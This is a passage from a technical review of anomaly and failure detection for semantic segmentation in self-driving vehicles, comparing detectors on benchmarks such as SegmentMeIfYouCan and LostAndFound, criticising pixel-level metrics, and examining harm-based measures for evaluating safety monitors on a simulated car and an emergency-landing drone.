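| RbA | real | 95.1 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
| UEM | real | 94.4 | 0.1 | 43.3 | 81.0 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | real | 93.2 | 0.2 | 68.2 | – | – | – |
| UNO | real | 93.2 | 0.2 | 77.7 | – | – | – |
| EAM | real | 92.9 | 0.5 | 75.6 | – | – | – |
| LR | real | 92.0 | 0.2 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100.0 | 72.6 |
| UNO, synthetic | generated | 89.0 | 0.6 | 76.3 | – | – | – |
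| PixOOD | none | 88.9 | 0.3 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| RbA | none | 87.9 | 3.3 | 50.4 | – | – | – |
| DenseHybrid | real | 87.1 | 0.2 | 50.7 | 78.7 | 2.1 | 52.3 |
| NFlowJS | generated | 85.6 | 0.4 | 50.4 | 89.3 | 0.7 | 61.8 |
| Maximized Entropy | real | 85.1 | 0.8 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 9.7 | 49.9 |

No detector is best on every measure. RbA has the highest AUPR on the obstacle track, but on LostAndFound it flags 22.6% of normal pixels when set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels (its FPR95). UEM has a low FPR95 on both benchmarks, but its low F1 shows that it tends to find obstacles in pieces. A vehicle needs to find whole objects and raise few false alarms, so UNO looks like the strongest choice on the obstacle track, although it has no LostAndFound result in these comparisons.

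No newer method has clearly replaced RbA. The journal version of *PixOOD*, accepted in 2026, still lists RbA's 95.1% as the highest AUPR on the obstacle track. On the anomaly track, which covers the whole street scene, UNO has overtaken RbA by 96.3% to 94.5%. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes PixOOD as ranked first on LostAndFound, but the table in PixOOD's own journal paper ranks NFlowJS higher, at 89.3%.

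A better image encoder can improve detection as much as a new method can. Maximized Entropy, a method from 2021, slightly outperformed PixOOD on LostAndFound, reaching 85.4% with the DINOv2 model used by Shoeb and colleagues. But a newer encoder is not always better. In tests by de Martino and colleagues, PixOOD reached 87.5% on LostAndFound with the smallest version of DINOv2 and 78.9% with the smallest version of the newer DINOv3.

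### Are the training objects still unknown?

If a detector was trained on images with suitcases pasted into them and then finds a suitcase on the road, it is unclear whether it has found an unknown object. The segmentation model has no class for suitcases, so any label it gives one is wrong, but the detector has seen suitcases before. Vojíř and colleagues object that choosing stand-in objects means assuming what anomalies look like, which defeats the purpose of looking for anomalies. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether such objects still count as out-of-distribution, and warn that a detector may overfit to the ones it has seen.

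Supporters of outlier exposure expect the detector to learn something more general than the objects it trains on, such as what makes an object stand out from a road. The two versions of UNO provide some evidence for this. The version trained on generated outliers instead of real COCO objects scored 4.2 points lower in AUPR and 1.4 points lower in F1 on the obstacle track, and 0.2 points lower in AUPR on the anomaly track. Familiarity with particular COCO objects therefore can't account for most of UNO's performance.

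*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) notes that the success of outlier exposure depends on how varied and relevant the outliers are, and Shoeb and colleagues say that few researchers have studied how to choose them. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) worked with object detectors, which draw boxes instead of labelling pixels. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, they used an image generator to insert unusual objects, such as penguins, into street photographs. The generator sometimes drew another car instead of a penguin, and training on that image would have taught the detector to treat cars as unknown, so a second model checked each insertion.

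The trained detector found 474 of 557 obstacles on a road-obstacle test set, while a detector trained only on known classes found 142. False detections also rose, from 144 to 471. Ilyas and colleagues found that labeling the inserted objects accurately mattered more than how many there were or what they were. This result may not fully apply to segmentation, but it suggests that careless pasting could do more harm than a narrow choice of objects.

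The ISSU benchmark provides a harder test with driving scenes from another country, India. It compares detectors trained on Indian roads with those trained on Cityscapes. The journal version of *PixOOD* reports the following AUPRs, in percent, for obstacles on the road in ISSU's static test set.

| Detector | Trained on Indian roads | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| RbA with stand-in objects | 95.8 | 76.1 |
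| RbA without them | 92.7 | 62.4 |
| UNO with stand-in objects | 94.0 | 66.3 |
| PixOOD, road and pavement only | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| PixOOD, all classes | 79.7 | 74.2 |

RbA lost about 20 points with stand-in objects and 30 without them, so the stand-ins did not cause the drop and may have reduced it. PixOOD hardly changed when it compared patches only with road and pavement, but lost 5.5 points when it used all classes. Its frozen general-purpose features probably help it on unfamiliar streets. The Mask2Former detectors also missed some thin obstacles completely. Vojíř and colleagues attribute the detectors' very high FPR95 to these misses. RbA trained on Cityscapes had an FPR95 of 68.9% even with stand-in objects.

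For a vehicle, finding a suitcase on the road matters more than whether the suitcase still counts as unknown. A manufacturer that knows what usually falls off lorries is sensible to train its detector on those objects. But the resulting AUPR measures performance on objects somewhat like the training ones, so it is weak evidence that the detector would find an obstacle nobody thought to include.

### The cost to known classes

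Outlier exposure can also make the model worse at segmenting known classes. Shoeb and colleagues found that it lowered their DINOv2 model's mIoU by about 2 points. In their other experiments, mIoU fell by 1.6 points with Maximized Entropy and 2.5 points with RbA. They consider this a poor trade-off because known objects are far more common on the road than unknown ones. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar drop in object detection, where average precision on known classes fell from 42.2% to 40.6%.

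Nayal and colleagues report that RbA barely lowered mIoU, from 82.25% to 82.20%. On the same Mask2Former network, DenseHybrid lowered it to 80.3% and PEBAL to 75.3%. Updating only a tiny part of the network probably protected the known classes, but Shoeb and colleagues measured a 2.5-point loss, which suggests that this result depends on the details of training.

Engineers can avoid the problem by leaving the segmentation model unchanged and training a separate module on the stand-in objects. UEM does this, so the labels that reach the planner stay the same. RPL similarly adds a module that learns to change the output on outlier pixels, and *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* (2024) describes it as leaving accuracy on known classes intact. UEM's AUPR on the obstacle track is less than a point below RbA's, so separating detection from segmentation need not reduce pixel-level detection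 accuracy much. However, the vehicle has to run the extra module on every frame, and if the module was trained on suitcases, detecting a suitcase doesn't show that it can find objects it was never taught.

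## What do the benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Most rankings of detectors use a few test sets, some with only a few dozen kinds of object. These sets allow a fair comparison on the same images, but the results are poor predictors of how often a detector would miss an obstacle or raise a false alarm in traffic. The usual tests count only pixels on the road, discard very small detections, and use the correct answers to set the alarm threshold. Even a detector with a perfect score on the obstacle track could still have a miss rate of several percent.

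### How researchers built the test sets

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues created the LostAndFound dataset (*Lost and Found*, 2016) by placing pallets, balls, tyres and other objects on streets and filming them from a car with a stereo camera. They recorded 112 sequences and labelled every tenth frame, which gave 2,104 labelled frames. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that they filmed in the Stuttgart area, mostly in housing areas, car parks and industrial estates. The labels cover only the obstacles and a rough outline of the free road. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), that outline is a simple quadrilateral that does not follow the true drivable area.

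The original LostAndFound labels also treat children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes has classes for people and bicycles. Chan and colleagues therefore removed those images, and most recent rankings use their filtered version. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) points out that only nine of the 35 test objects are missing from the training portion, so a detector trained on LostAndFound has already seen most of the objects it is tested on.

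For *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) pasted objects from 12 classes, such as cows, sofas and boats, onto Cityscapes images at random sizes and positions instead of staging real obstacles. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the lighting and orientation of pasted objects don't match the scene, so a detector can succeed by finding traces of editing. Blum and colleagues had foreseen this risk and included 375 real LostAndFound images as a check. They also created a set that takes new objects from the web every three months, to expose detectors tuned to the fixed test objects.

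StreetHazards uses simulation instead. Hendrycks and colleagues inserted 3D models into a driving simulator and re-rendered the whole scene so that the objects' lighting and orientation match their surroundings. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports a test set of 1,500 images with 250 anomalous objects. The street is still artificial, and Chan and colleagues consider such images unrepresentative of real situations. The companion set, BDD-Anomaly, has real photographs, but its "unknown" objects belong to three uncommon classes that the researchers withheld from training. These objects are also much larger than lost cargo. Anomalies fill 0.83% of the average BDD-Anomaly image, compared with 0.11% in LostAndFound.

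Chan and colleagues built the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan from openly licensed web photographs of subjects such as animals and unusual vehicles. For the obstacle track, they placed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Germany and Switzerland. They keep the test labels secret, which makes it harder to tune a detector to them.

| Test set | Images | Labelled objects | Kinds of object | Origin of the objects |
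|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, filtered test set | 1,043 | 1,709 | 7 | placed on real streets |
| Fishyscapes Static, test set | 1,000 | – | 12 | pasted from other photographs |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, test set | 275 | – | – | LostAndFound, with new labels |
| StreetHazards, test set | 1,500 | – | 250 | rendered in a simulator |
| BDD-Anomaly, test set | 810 | 1,231 | 3 | real traffic, withheld from training |
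| Anomaly track | 100 | 262 | 26 | real scenes found on the web |
| Obstacle track | 327 | 388 | 31 | placed on real roads |

Shoeb and colleagues consider the street scenes in current test sets too simple, which they attribute mainly to the need to record them safely. Few of the unknown objects move or are partly hidden. On the obstacle track, road surrounds every obstacle, so no image shows anything like a dog stepping out between parked cars. Images without unusual objects are also scarce. Blum and colleagues removed such images from LostAndFound, and every image on the anomaly track contains at least one unusual object. These sets therefore measure false alarms only in images that also contain an unusual object, but a car spends nearly all its time on roads without one.

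### Counting objects instead of pixels

In the earlier example, a detector found a 40,000-pixel obstacle, missed the 2,000-pixel box, and had a recall of just over 95%. If it also flags three specks of road of 100 pixels each, its precision is 99.3%, and its pixel-level F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 97%. If we count objects instead of pixels, the same detector has one hit, one miss and three false alarms.

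Component-level scores are based on this second count. A component is a connected patch of pixels with the same label. Chan and colleagues judge each labelled object by an adjusted IoU, called sIoU:

sIoU = |object ∩ flagged| / |object ∪ flagged, without other objects' pixels|,

where "flagged" means all flagged regions that touch the object. The object counts as found if its sIoU is above a threshold τ. Each flagged region is judged by its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its pixels that lie on labelled objects. If the PPV is τ or less, the region counts as a false alarm. The F1 score is then

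F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP),

where TP is the number of objects found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false regions. In the example, it is 2 / (2 + 1 + 3), or 33%.

If the detector instead covers 1,500 pixels of the box and 500 pixels of road beside it, the sIoU is 1,500 / 2,500, or 0.6. The box counts as found at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.7. The benchmark averages F1 over eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75, so an inaccurate outline lowers the score even when the object is clearly detected. Splitting an object into fragments doesn't in itself lower the score, because the fragments count together, so fragments alone can't explain UEM's low F1 on the obstacle track. Its average PPV there is only 41.2%, which suggests false or oversized regions.

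The two kinds of score can rank detectors differently. On the obstacle track in the tests by Chan and colleagues, SynBoost had a much higher AUPR than the erasing detector (70.3% against 52.6%), but their average F1 scores were almost equal (40.4% and 40.2%). At the most lenient threshold, the erasing detector missed 79 of the 388 obstacles and SynBoost missed 133, but SynBoost raised fewer false alarms (352 against 580). Which detector is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and neither AUPR nor F1 takes that into account.

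Pinggera and colleagues had already recognised the bias towards large objects in 2016. They plotted the share of each object's pixels that a method found against the method's false detections per frame. Their best methods found about 40% of the pixels at three false detections per frame. An engineer can interpret this result more easily than an F1 score because it keeps false detections separate.

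### What LR's scores hide

LR, which scores whole segments from Segment Anything, has the second-highest AUPR on LostAndFound in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, at 83.7%. Its FPR95 is 100%, the worst possible value, probably because more than 5% of the obstacle pixels got no segment. The share without a segment can be at most about 16%, because the AUPR can't be much higher than the share of obstacle pixels that LR scored above plain road.

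Many of the obstacles in a test set can make up only a small share of its obstacle pixels. If a set has 20 nearby obstacles of 7,000 pixels each and 80 distant ones of 300 pixels each, a detector that misses 40 of the distant ones and makes no other mistake loses only 7% of the obstacle pixels. Its AUPR is about 93%, although it misses 40% of the obstacles.

LR's own results are consistent with a loss on that scale. Its F1 of 72.6% is the highest in the survey's LostAndFound ranking, and its average PPV is 95.9%, so it raises few false alarms. Together, these figures imply that LR missed, or covered too poorly, roughly four in ten objects when averaged over the thresholds. A cautious detector like this can still score well on F1, which gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, although a missed obstacle may be far more dangerous.

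### What happens off the road

Only about 39% of the pixels on the obstacle track count towards the score, and only about 15% in the LostAndFound test images. The rest lie outside the labelled road. A vehicle has no hand-drawn road outline, so Shoeb and colleagues note that in practice another network usually has to outline the road. If that network leaves an obstacle outside the road, the obstacle goes unchecked, as happened with the erasing detector.

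In July 2026, de Martino and colleagues tested the effect of removing the outline. They ran PixOOD, which compares image patches with stored examples of known classes, on 1,203 LostAndFound frames. On the road region, it reached an AUPR of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8%. On the full frame, the AUPR fell to 0.2% and the FPR95 rose to 70.5%. The researchers conclude that the standard test overstates performance in real use.

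However, their full-frame test is flawed. They describe LostAndFound as completely labelled, but Pinggera and colleagues labelled only the obstacles and the free road. Removing the road outline therefore made every unlabelled pixel count as normal, even where it showed a real unknown object. Lis and colleagues had encountered this problem in 2019, when they tested the original resynthesis detector on whole LostAndFound images. Some of its apparent false alarms were real, unlabelled objects, such as a garbage bin.

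The published figures give a rough estimate of how much such objects matter. Labelled road makes up 15.3% of the pixels, obstacles 0.1%, and unlabelled areas the other 84.6%. At the threshold where PixOOD catches 95% of the obstacle pixels, it flags 1.8% of the road (about 0.3% of the image) and about 70% of the image as a whole. Almost all of that 70% must lie in the unlabelled areas, of which it flags about 83%. Garbage bins and other forgotten objects can't cover nearly that much of a street photograph, so most of these alarms must be on ordinary surroundings such as buildings and trees.

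AUPR is more sensitive to missing labels than FPR95. If unlabelled objects covered 1% of the image and all scored higher than the labelled ones, they would keep the AUPR below 11%. The fall in AUPR from 87.5% to 0.2% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much worse PixOOD performs off the road, but missing labels cannot easily explain the rise in FPR95.

The version of PixOOD may also matter. De Martino and colleagues describe a score that compares each patch with all 19 Cityscapes classes, so it should not flag most buildings. But their 87.5% on the road is much closer to the published score for the road-and-pavement version (85.1%) than for the all-class version (64.2%). If they used the road-and-pavement version, alarms off the road would be expected.

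Fishyscapes allows a cleaner comparison, because Blum and colleagues relabelled its LostAndFound images across the whole frame. They argued that an object is easy to tell apart from asphalt but harder to tell apart from buildings. Chan and colleagues ran the same detectors on the 100 Fishyscapes validation images and on the filtered LostAndFound test set. The table gives their results in percent, with pixels of unknown objects as positives.

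| Detector | Full-frame AUPR | Full-frame FPR95 | Road-only AUPR | Road-only FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 5.6 | 40.5 | 30.1 | 33.2 |
| Embedding Density | 8.9 | 42.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |
| Original resynthesis | 5.1 | 29.8 | 57.1 | 8.8 |
| Maximized Entropy | 44.3 | 37.7 | 77.9 | 9.7 |
| SynBoost | 64.9 | 30.9 | 81.8 | 4.6 |

The images differ, and AUPR drops partly because obstacle pixels are rarer in a full frame. FPR95 doesn't depend on how rare they are, and for four of the five detectors it is three to seven times as high on the full frame. The road-only test therefore hides many false alarms, though properly labelled images show no collapse to 0.2%. Lis and colleagues did the reverse in their work on the erasing detector, restricting the Fishyscapes images to the road. Scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable even when they use the same photographs.

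### Small regions and the choice of threshold

Before counting components, the standard SegmentMeIfYouCan procedure deletes every flagged region smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track or 500 pixels on the anomaly track. Chan and colleagues based these limits on the smallest labelled objects, so the filter shouldn't remove a fully outlined object, but it can remove a partial detection.

A vehicle has no guarantee about the size of the next obstacle. With the LostAndFound camera, which has a focal length of 2,300 pixels, an object 20 centimetres wide and high covers fewer than 50 pixels beyond about 65 metres. Shoeb and colleagues object that the filter discards the fine detail that makes segmentation useful for small debris, and that it does not penalize detectors for tiny, scattered false alarms.

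An ensemble on the anomaly track is an extreme example of such scattering. At τ = 0.5, it produced 1,511 false regions with the filter and 1,528,861 (about 15,000 per image) without it. The counts for most other detectors hardly changed.

The component-level scores also require a threshold for flagging pixels. By default, the benchmark uses the test labels to choose the threshold with the highest pixel-level F1 on the test images. FPR95 also uses the labels, to find the threshold at which a detector catches 95% of the positive pixels. A vehicle on the road has no labels, so it must use a threshold that engineers chose beforehand.

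This procedure doesn't always give a detector its best score. Chan and colleagues tried other thresholds and found that the default was close to the best for most methods, but plain softmax could have gained 4.1 points of F1 on the obstacle track. They also let researchers submit their own masks, which makes both the filter and the default threshold optional. *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* describes one way to produce such masks, a detector called DetSeg that finds all objects, discards the known ones and outlines the rest without searching for a threshold.

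Shoeb and colleagues raise a larger concern, that the benchmark doesn't show how sensitive a detector is to its threshold. Suppose one detector scores every road pixel at most 0.2 and every obstacle pixel at least 0.8, while another scores road pixels at most 0.020 and obstacle pixels at least 0.021. Both get perfect results on every measure above. If wet asphalt raises all the road scores by 0.01, the first detector still works at any threshold near 0.5, but the second may flag the whole road.

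### Ordinary errors and unknown objects in one test

The test sets above contain almost no information about ordinary mistakes, such as the person labelled as a pole. The 2024 BRAVO challenge, described by Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, tested both kinds of failure. It combined real bad-weather images from ACDC and images of real unknown objects from SegmentMeIfYouCan with altered Cityscapes images. Of the altered images, 500 have raindrops on the lens, 308 have light flares, 656 have generated unknown objects, and 329 have random backgrounds in place of road and pavement.

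Each entry received two scores. The semantic score combines accuracy with how well the model's confidence matched its correctness, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how well the model found unknown objects. The final ranking used the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low. The winning entry had a semantic score of 69.8 and an OOD score of 88.1, for a final score of 77.9. Another entry scored 66.3 and 22.5, for a final score of 33.6.

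The two scores were uncorrelated across the nearly 100 submissions (R = −0.05). A good semantic score did not indicate that an entry would find unknown objects. Several submissions came from the same teams and differed only in small details, so this result applies to the contest rather than to segmentation models in general.

The winning team, from Eindhoven University of Technology, also found that its more accurate models tended to be worse at detecting their own errors. The table shows DINOv2 encoders of increasing size with a simple linear decoder, and the largest one with a Mask2Former decoder. All figures except the OOD score are percentages, and AUPR-Error again counts wrongly labelled pixels as positives.

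| Model | mIoU | AUPR-Error | AUROC | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, linear | 66.5 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 70.6 |
| Base, linear | 71.7 | 43.3 | 92.3 | 81.4 |
| Large, linear | 75.9 | 41.2 | 92.3 | 84.8 |
| Giant, linear | 77.6 | 39.3 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| Giant, Mask2Former | 78.2 | 23.2 | 87.9 | 92.1 |

Among the linear models, AUPR-Error falls as accuracy rises, but AUROC stays almost the same. The steady AUROC supports the team's suspicion that errors may simply be harder to find when they are rarer. Suppose a confidence score catches half of the errors and flags 5% of the correct pixels. About 53% of the flagged pixels are errors if 10% of all pixels are wrong, but only about 34% are errors if 5% of all pixels are wrong, even though the score separates right from wrong equally well in both cases.

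Mask2Former is a different case, because its AUROC also falls. A threshold that accepts 95% of its correct pixels also accepts 63.6% of its wrong ones, compared with 37.6% for the same encoder with a linear decoder. Yet it was the best of these models at finding unknown objects. An engineer who chose it for its OOD score would get poor warnings about ordinary mistakes, at least with the simple confidence score the team used.

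### How much a perfect score would prove

Suppose a detector found all 388 obstacles on the obstacle track. If p is the true miss rate and the obstacles are independent trials, the chance of n finds in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 388, the limit is 0.8%. But the 388 obstacles are repeated views of only 31 distinct ones. A detector that recognises a sleigh in one photograph will probably recognise it in the next, so later views add little evidence. If only distinct obstacles count, n is 31 and the limit rises to 9.2%. The scene may matter as well, since a detector that works on one snowy road will probably work in every photograph taken there. The table applies the formula to the numbers of objects, kinds and scenes that Chan and colleagues list.

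| Test set | Objects | Limit | Kinds | Limit | Scenes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle track | 388 | 0.8% | 31 | 9.2% | 8 | 31% |
| LostAndFound, filtered | 1,709 | 0.2% | 7 | 35% | 12 | 22% |
| Anomaly track | 262 | 1.1% | 26 | 11% | 100 | 3.0% |

The number of kinds depends on how finely one sorts the objects. Counting each of the 35 individual objects in the original LostAndFound test set as its own kind, instead of using seven categories, would lower that limit from 35% to 8%.

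The correct limit probably lies between the extremes. Each distinct obstacle on the obstacle track appears about 12.5 times on average. If the results for two views of the same obstacle have a correlation of 0.5, the 388 views are equivalent to about 388 / (1 + 11.5 × 0.5), or 57, independent views, and the limit is 5%.

Current detectors still score well below perfect on metrics that count whole objects, so for now their known misses matter more than this limit. But the small number of obstacles already affects comparisons. Each of the 31 distinct obstacles is about 3% of the total, so a single one could account for a lead of less than a point in AUPR, such as RbA's over UEM.

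These limits also apply only to obstacles like those in the test. Chan and colleagues chose objects they had available that could plausibly appear on a street, and they warn that the benchmark cannot certify a system for real use. To show a miss rate below 1% across distinct obstacles, a system would have to detect about 300 different ones without a miss, nearly ten times as many as the obstacle track contains.

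## How can a detector be scored by the harm it prevents?

A failure detector prevents harm only if its alarms make the vehicle act more safely. Benchmark scores don't measure this. The direct way to measure it is to run the same scenes with and without the detector, then compare the accidents and the journeys lost to false alarms. In two tests of this kind, the monitors looked much less useful than their error-detection scores suggested.

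### Errors or unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors, not just unfamiliar inputs, and they also measured how much the difference matters. They used three collections of small images as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three of new classes, three of altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three of adversarial attacks. Testing two networks on each of the 27 pairings gave 54 cases.

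They first simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which accepts every familiar image and rejects every unfamiliar one. Even on new classes, where every unfamiliar image is an error by definition, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half the cases. On altered and attacked images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses the network's errors on familiar ones, and the share of errors it misses depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a test has 10,000 familiar images, of which the network gets 6.3% wrong, and 10,000 images of new classes, all of which it gets wrong. The detector misses 630 of 10,630 errors, or 6%. If only 100 images show new classes, it misses 630 of 730, or 86%. Unknown objects are rare on most roads, so the second case is closer to ordinary driving.

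Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors under both definitions of success, and the rankings changed. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training features of each class and rejects anything that falls outside. It was clearly the most cautious monitor when they counted errors caught, but not when they counted unfamiliar images caught. When they left out the training images that the network had got wrong, its average recall rose from 75% to 77% and its precision stayed at 68%.

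These results are all for image classifiers, and the percentages don't apply to segmentation because almost every street image contains some wrong pixels. The rankings probably change in segmentation too, since the BRAVO winners' best model for detecting unknown objects was also their worst at flagging ordinary mistakes.

Counting errors is still too crude for segmentation because it ignores how much harm each error could cause. A detector could catch 95% of the wrong pixels, most of them along the edges of trees and kerbs, but miss a person labelled as a pole.

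### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that depend on what happens after the alarm. Each test scene gets a safety score and a mission score, which reflects how well the vehicle does its job. Let S and M be the averages of these scores over all scenes, f the model, f* a model that makes no mistakes, and f + m the model with its monitor. Then

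Safety Gain = S(f + m) − S(f),

Residual Hazard = S(f*) − S(f + m),

Availability Cost = M(f) − M(f + m).

Adding the first two cancels S(f + m) and leaves S(f*) − S(f), the hazard of the model without a monitor. This total is the same for every monitor, so a higher Safety Gain means less remaining hazard. Safety Gain can be negative, which means the monitor has made the system more dangerous.

Suppose a car drives through the same 1,000 scenes with and without a monitor. Without the monitor, the car collides in 40 scenes. The monitor prevents 30 of these collisions by stopping the car. It also stops the car unnecessarily in 100 of the other 960 scenes, and in five of those a vehicle behind hits the car. A scene scores 1 for safety if there is no collision, and 1 for the mission if the car completes the scene without stopping.

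| | Collisions | Safety score | Scenes completed | Mission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 0 | 1.000 | 1,000 | 1.000 |
| Model alone | 40 | 0.960 | 960 | 0.960 |
| Model with monitor | 15 | 0.985 | 860 | 0.860 |

The Safety Gain is 0.025 and the Residual Hazard is 0.015, which add up to the original hazard of 0.040. The Availability Cost is 0.100. The monitor detected 75% of the dangerous errors but removed only 62.5% of the hazard, because some of its false alarms caused collisions. The car made four needless stops for every collision prevented, after subtracting the collisions that the monitor caused.

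The usual evaluation is a special case of these measures. If the safety score is 0 for every error that the monitor misses and 1 otherwise, the Safety Gain divided by the error rate is the monitor's recall. This scoring treats all missed errors as equally harmful and false alarms as harmless.

### A braking car and a landing drone

Guerin and colleagues tried both kinds of scoring on a car in the CARLA driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if an object detector draws a box around the person inside a danger zone. The monitor stops the car when the image has too little contrast or when boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing patches of the image.

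The other case, which uses segmentation, comes from Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022). *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* describes a system for a drone that has to land in a city. A network labels a photograph taken from about 50 metres up, and the software looks for circles that contain no road, car or building. The circles may contain people because the drone descends by parachute. The software ranks the circles by the classes inside them (low vegetation is best, trees are worst) and by their distance from forbidden areas.

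Segmenting the whole 4K photograph would take about a minute, so the network segments a smaller copy. The monitor then runs the network on a full-resolution patch around the best circle and rejects the circle if any forbidden pixel appears. The software moves down the list until a circle passes. If none does, the drone switches off its motors and opens the parachute where it is. On hand-drawn label maps, the search for circles produced no dangerous choices, which suggests that most of the danger comes from wrong labels.

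In the table, the first row for each vehicle scores the monitor as an error detector, and the second scores what happened to the vehicle. The drone tests used 70 photographs and five altered versions of each.

| Test | What counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
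| Drone | dangerous circles accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone | safety of the final landing place | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

Judged as an error detector, the car's monitor removed 76% of the hazard with little downside. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car spent 80% less time driving. The accident figures are based on only about eight accidents in 53 runs (15%), four of which the monitor prevented.

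The Availability Cost rose so much because an alarm stops the car for the rest of the run, and each run lasts 220 frames. A single false alarm in frame 44 counts as one lost frame in the first evaluation and 176 lost frames, or 80% of the run, in the second. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose far less time. The simulated car also stops instantly, which makes the monitor look better than it would on a real road.

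For the drone, the share of hazard removed fell from 80% to about a third. If the monitor rejects the only safe circle in view, the drone comes down wherever it is, perhaps over a road. A score that counts only the dangerous circles the monitor accepts misses this harm. A stricter monitor is therefore not always safer, although Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet found their complete system much safer than opening the parachute at once.

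### Weighting errors by place, speed and injury

Simulating every scene is expensive. A cheaper approach is to keep the labelled test images and give more weight to the errors that could hurt someone. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, do this with three rules. They ignore errors outside a critical region at the bottom centre of the image, as well as errors on the border between two objects where the model chose the label from the other side. They then slide squares of k by k pixels over the remaining errors and call the image unsafe if, for any k of at least 20,

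wrong pixels in the square / k² ≥ 0.5.

The fallen box from the earlier example covers 2,000 pixels, all labelled as road. A 20-by-20-pixel square fits inside it and contains only errors, so the image is unsafe, even though the IoU for road is 0.997. An error one pixel wide along the straight side of a bus fills only 5% of such a square. Cheng and colleagues show a Cityscapes image that is unsafe with 86% of its pixels correct and another that is safe with 84% correct.

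Two images are only an illustration, and the metric ignores speed and who might be hurt. It also rates a segmentation model, not a failure detector. Engineers could adapt it by applying the squares only to errors that the detector did not flag.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, include speed and injury, but for object and lane detection. Each missed object gets a weight C × I, where C is how critical the object is and I is how severe a collision would be. If t is the time to collision in seconds, one part of C is

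C = 1 / (1 + exp(3(t − 2.5))).

C is 0.99 for a collision one second away, 0.82 at two seconds and 0.01 at four. Pedestrians within about five or six metres always have a C of 1 because they can change direction abruptly.

For pedestrians, the severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents. With speed V in km/h and age A in years, the probability of death or serious injury is

1 / (1 + exp(2.9893 − 0.0013V² − 0.0286A)).

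For a 40-year-old, that is 34% at 30 km/h and 80% at 50 km/h. EPSM rescales these values to severities of 0.27 and 0.64, so missing the same person counts more than twice as much at the higher speed. The worst object in a scene counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, so many correct detections cannot outweigh one dangerous miss.

In one simulated scene, the car approaches a junction without detecting a vehicle that is about to hit it from the left. The F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. However, the detections came from a statistical sensor model, and Gamerdinger and colleagues compared their score with other scores, not with how many crashes a car using those detections would have.

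Deciding which objects are critical is uncertain. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested common rules on about 5.5 million labelled objects from simulated accident scenarios. Time to collision alone found only 3% of the critical pedestrians. Over all types of road user, the best existing rule reached an F1 of 0.35 and a trained random forest reached 0.94. The 0.94 is probably optimistic, since Gamerdinger and colleagues chose the decision threshold on the test data, and the labels came from rules.

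Of these metrics, only the one by Cheng and colleagues works on segmentation, and it leaves out speed and injury. Adding them would require more than the label map, because the distance and speed of a cluster of wrong pixels must come from another sensor or a depth estimate. Accident statistics also provide little information about what happens when a car hits an unknown object.

### Choosing a threshold without examples of the unknown

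Guérin and colleagues gave each monitor that needed a threshold the one with the best F1, and did not study how to choose it. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when engineers have to choose the threshold in advance. They used the same image collections with four monitors and nine kinds of threat, which gave 216 cases. In each case, they tuned the threshold on ordinary images alone, then again with added examples of the threat the monitor would face, of the eight other threats, or of both.

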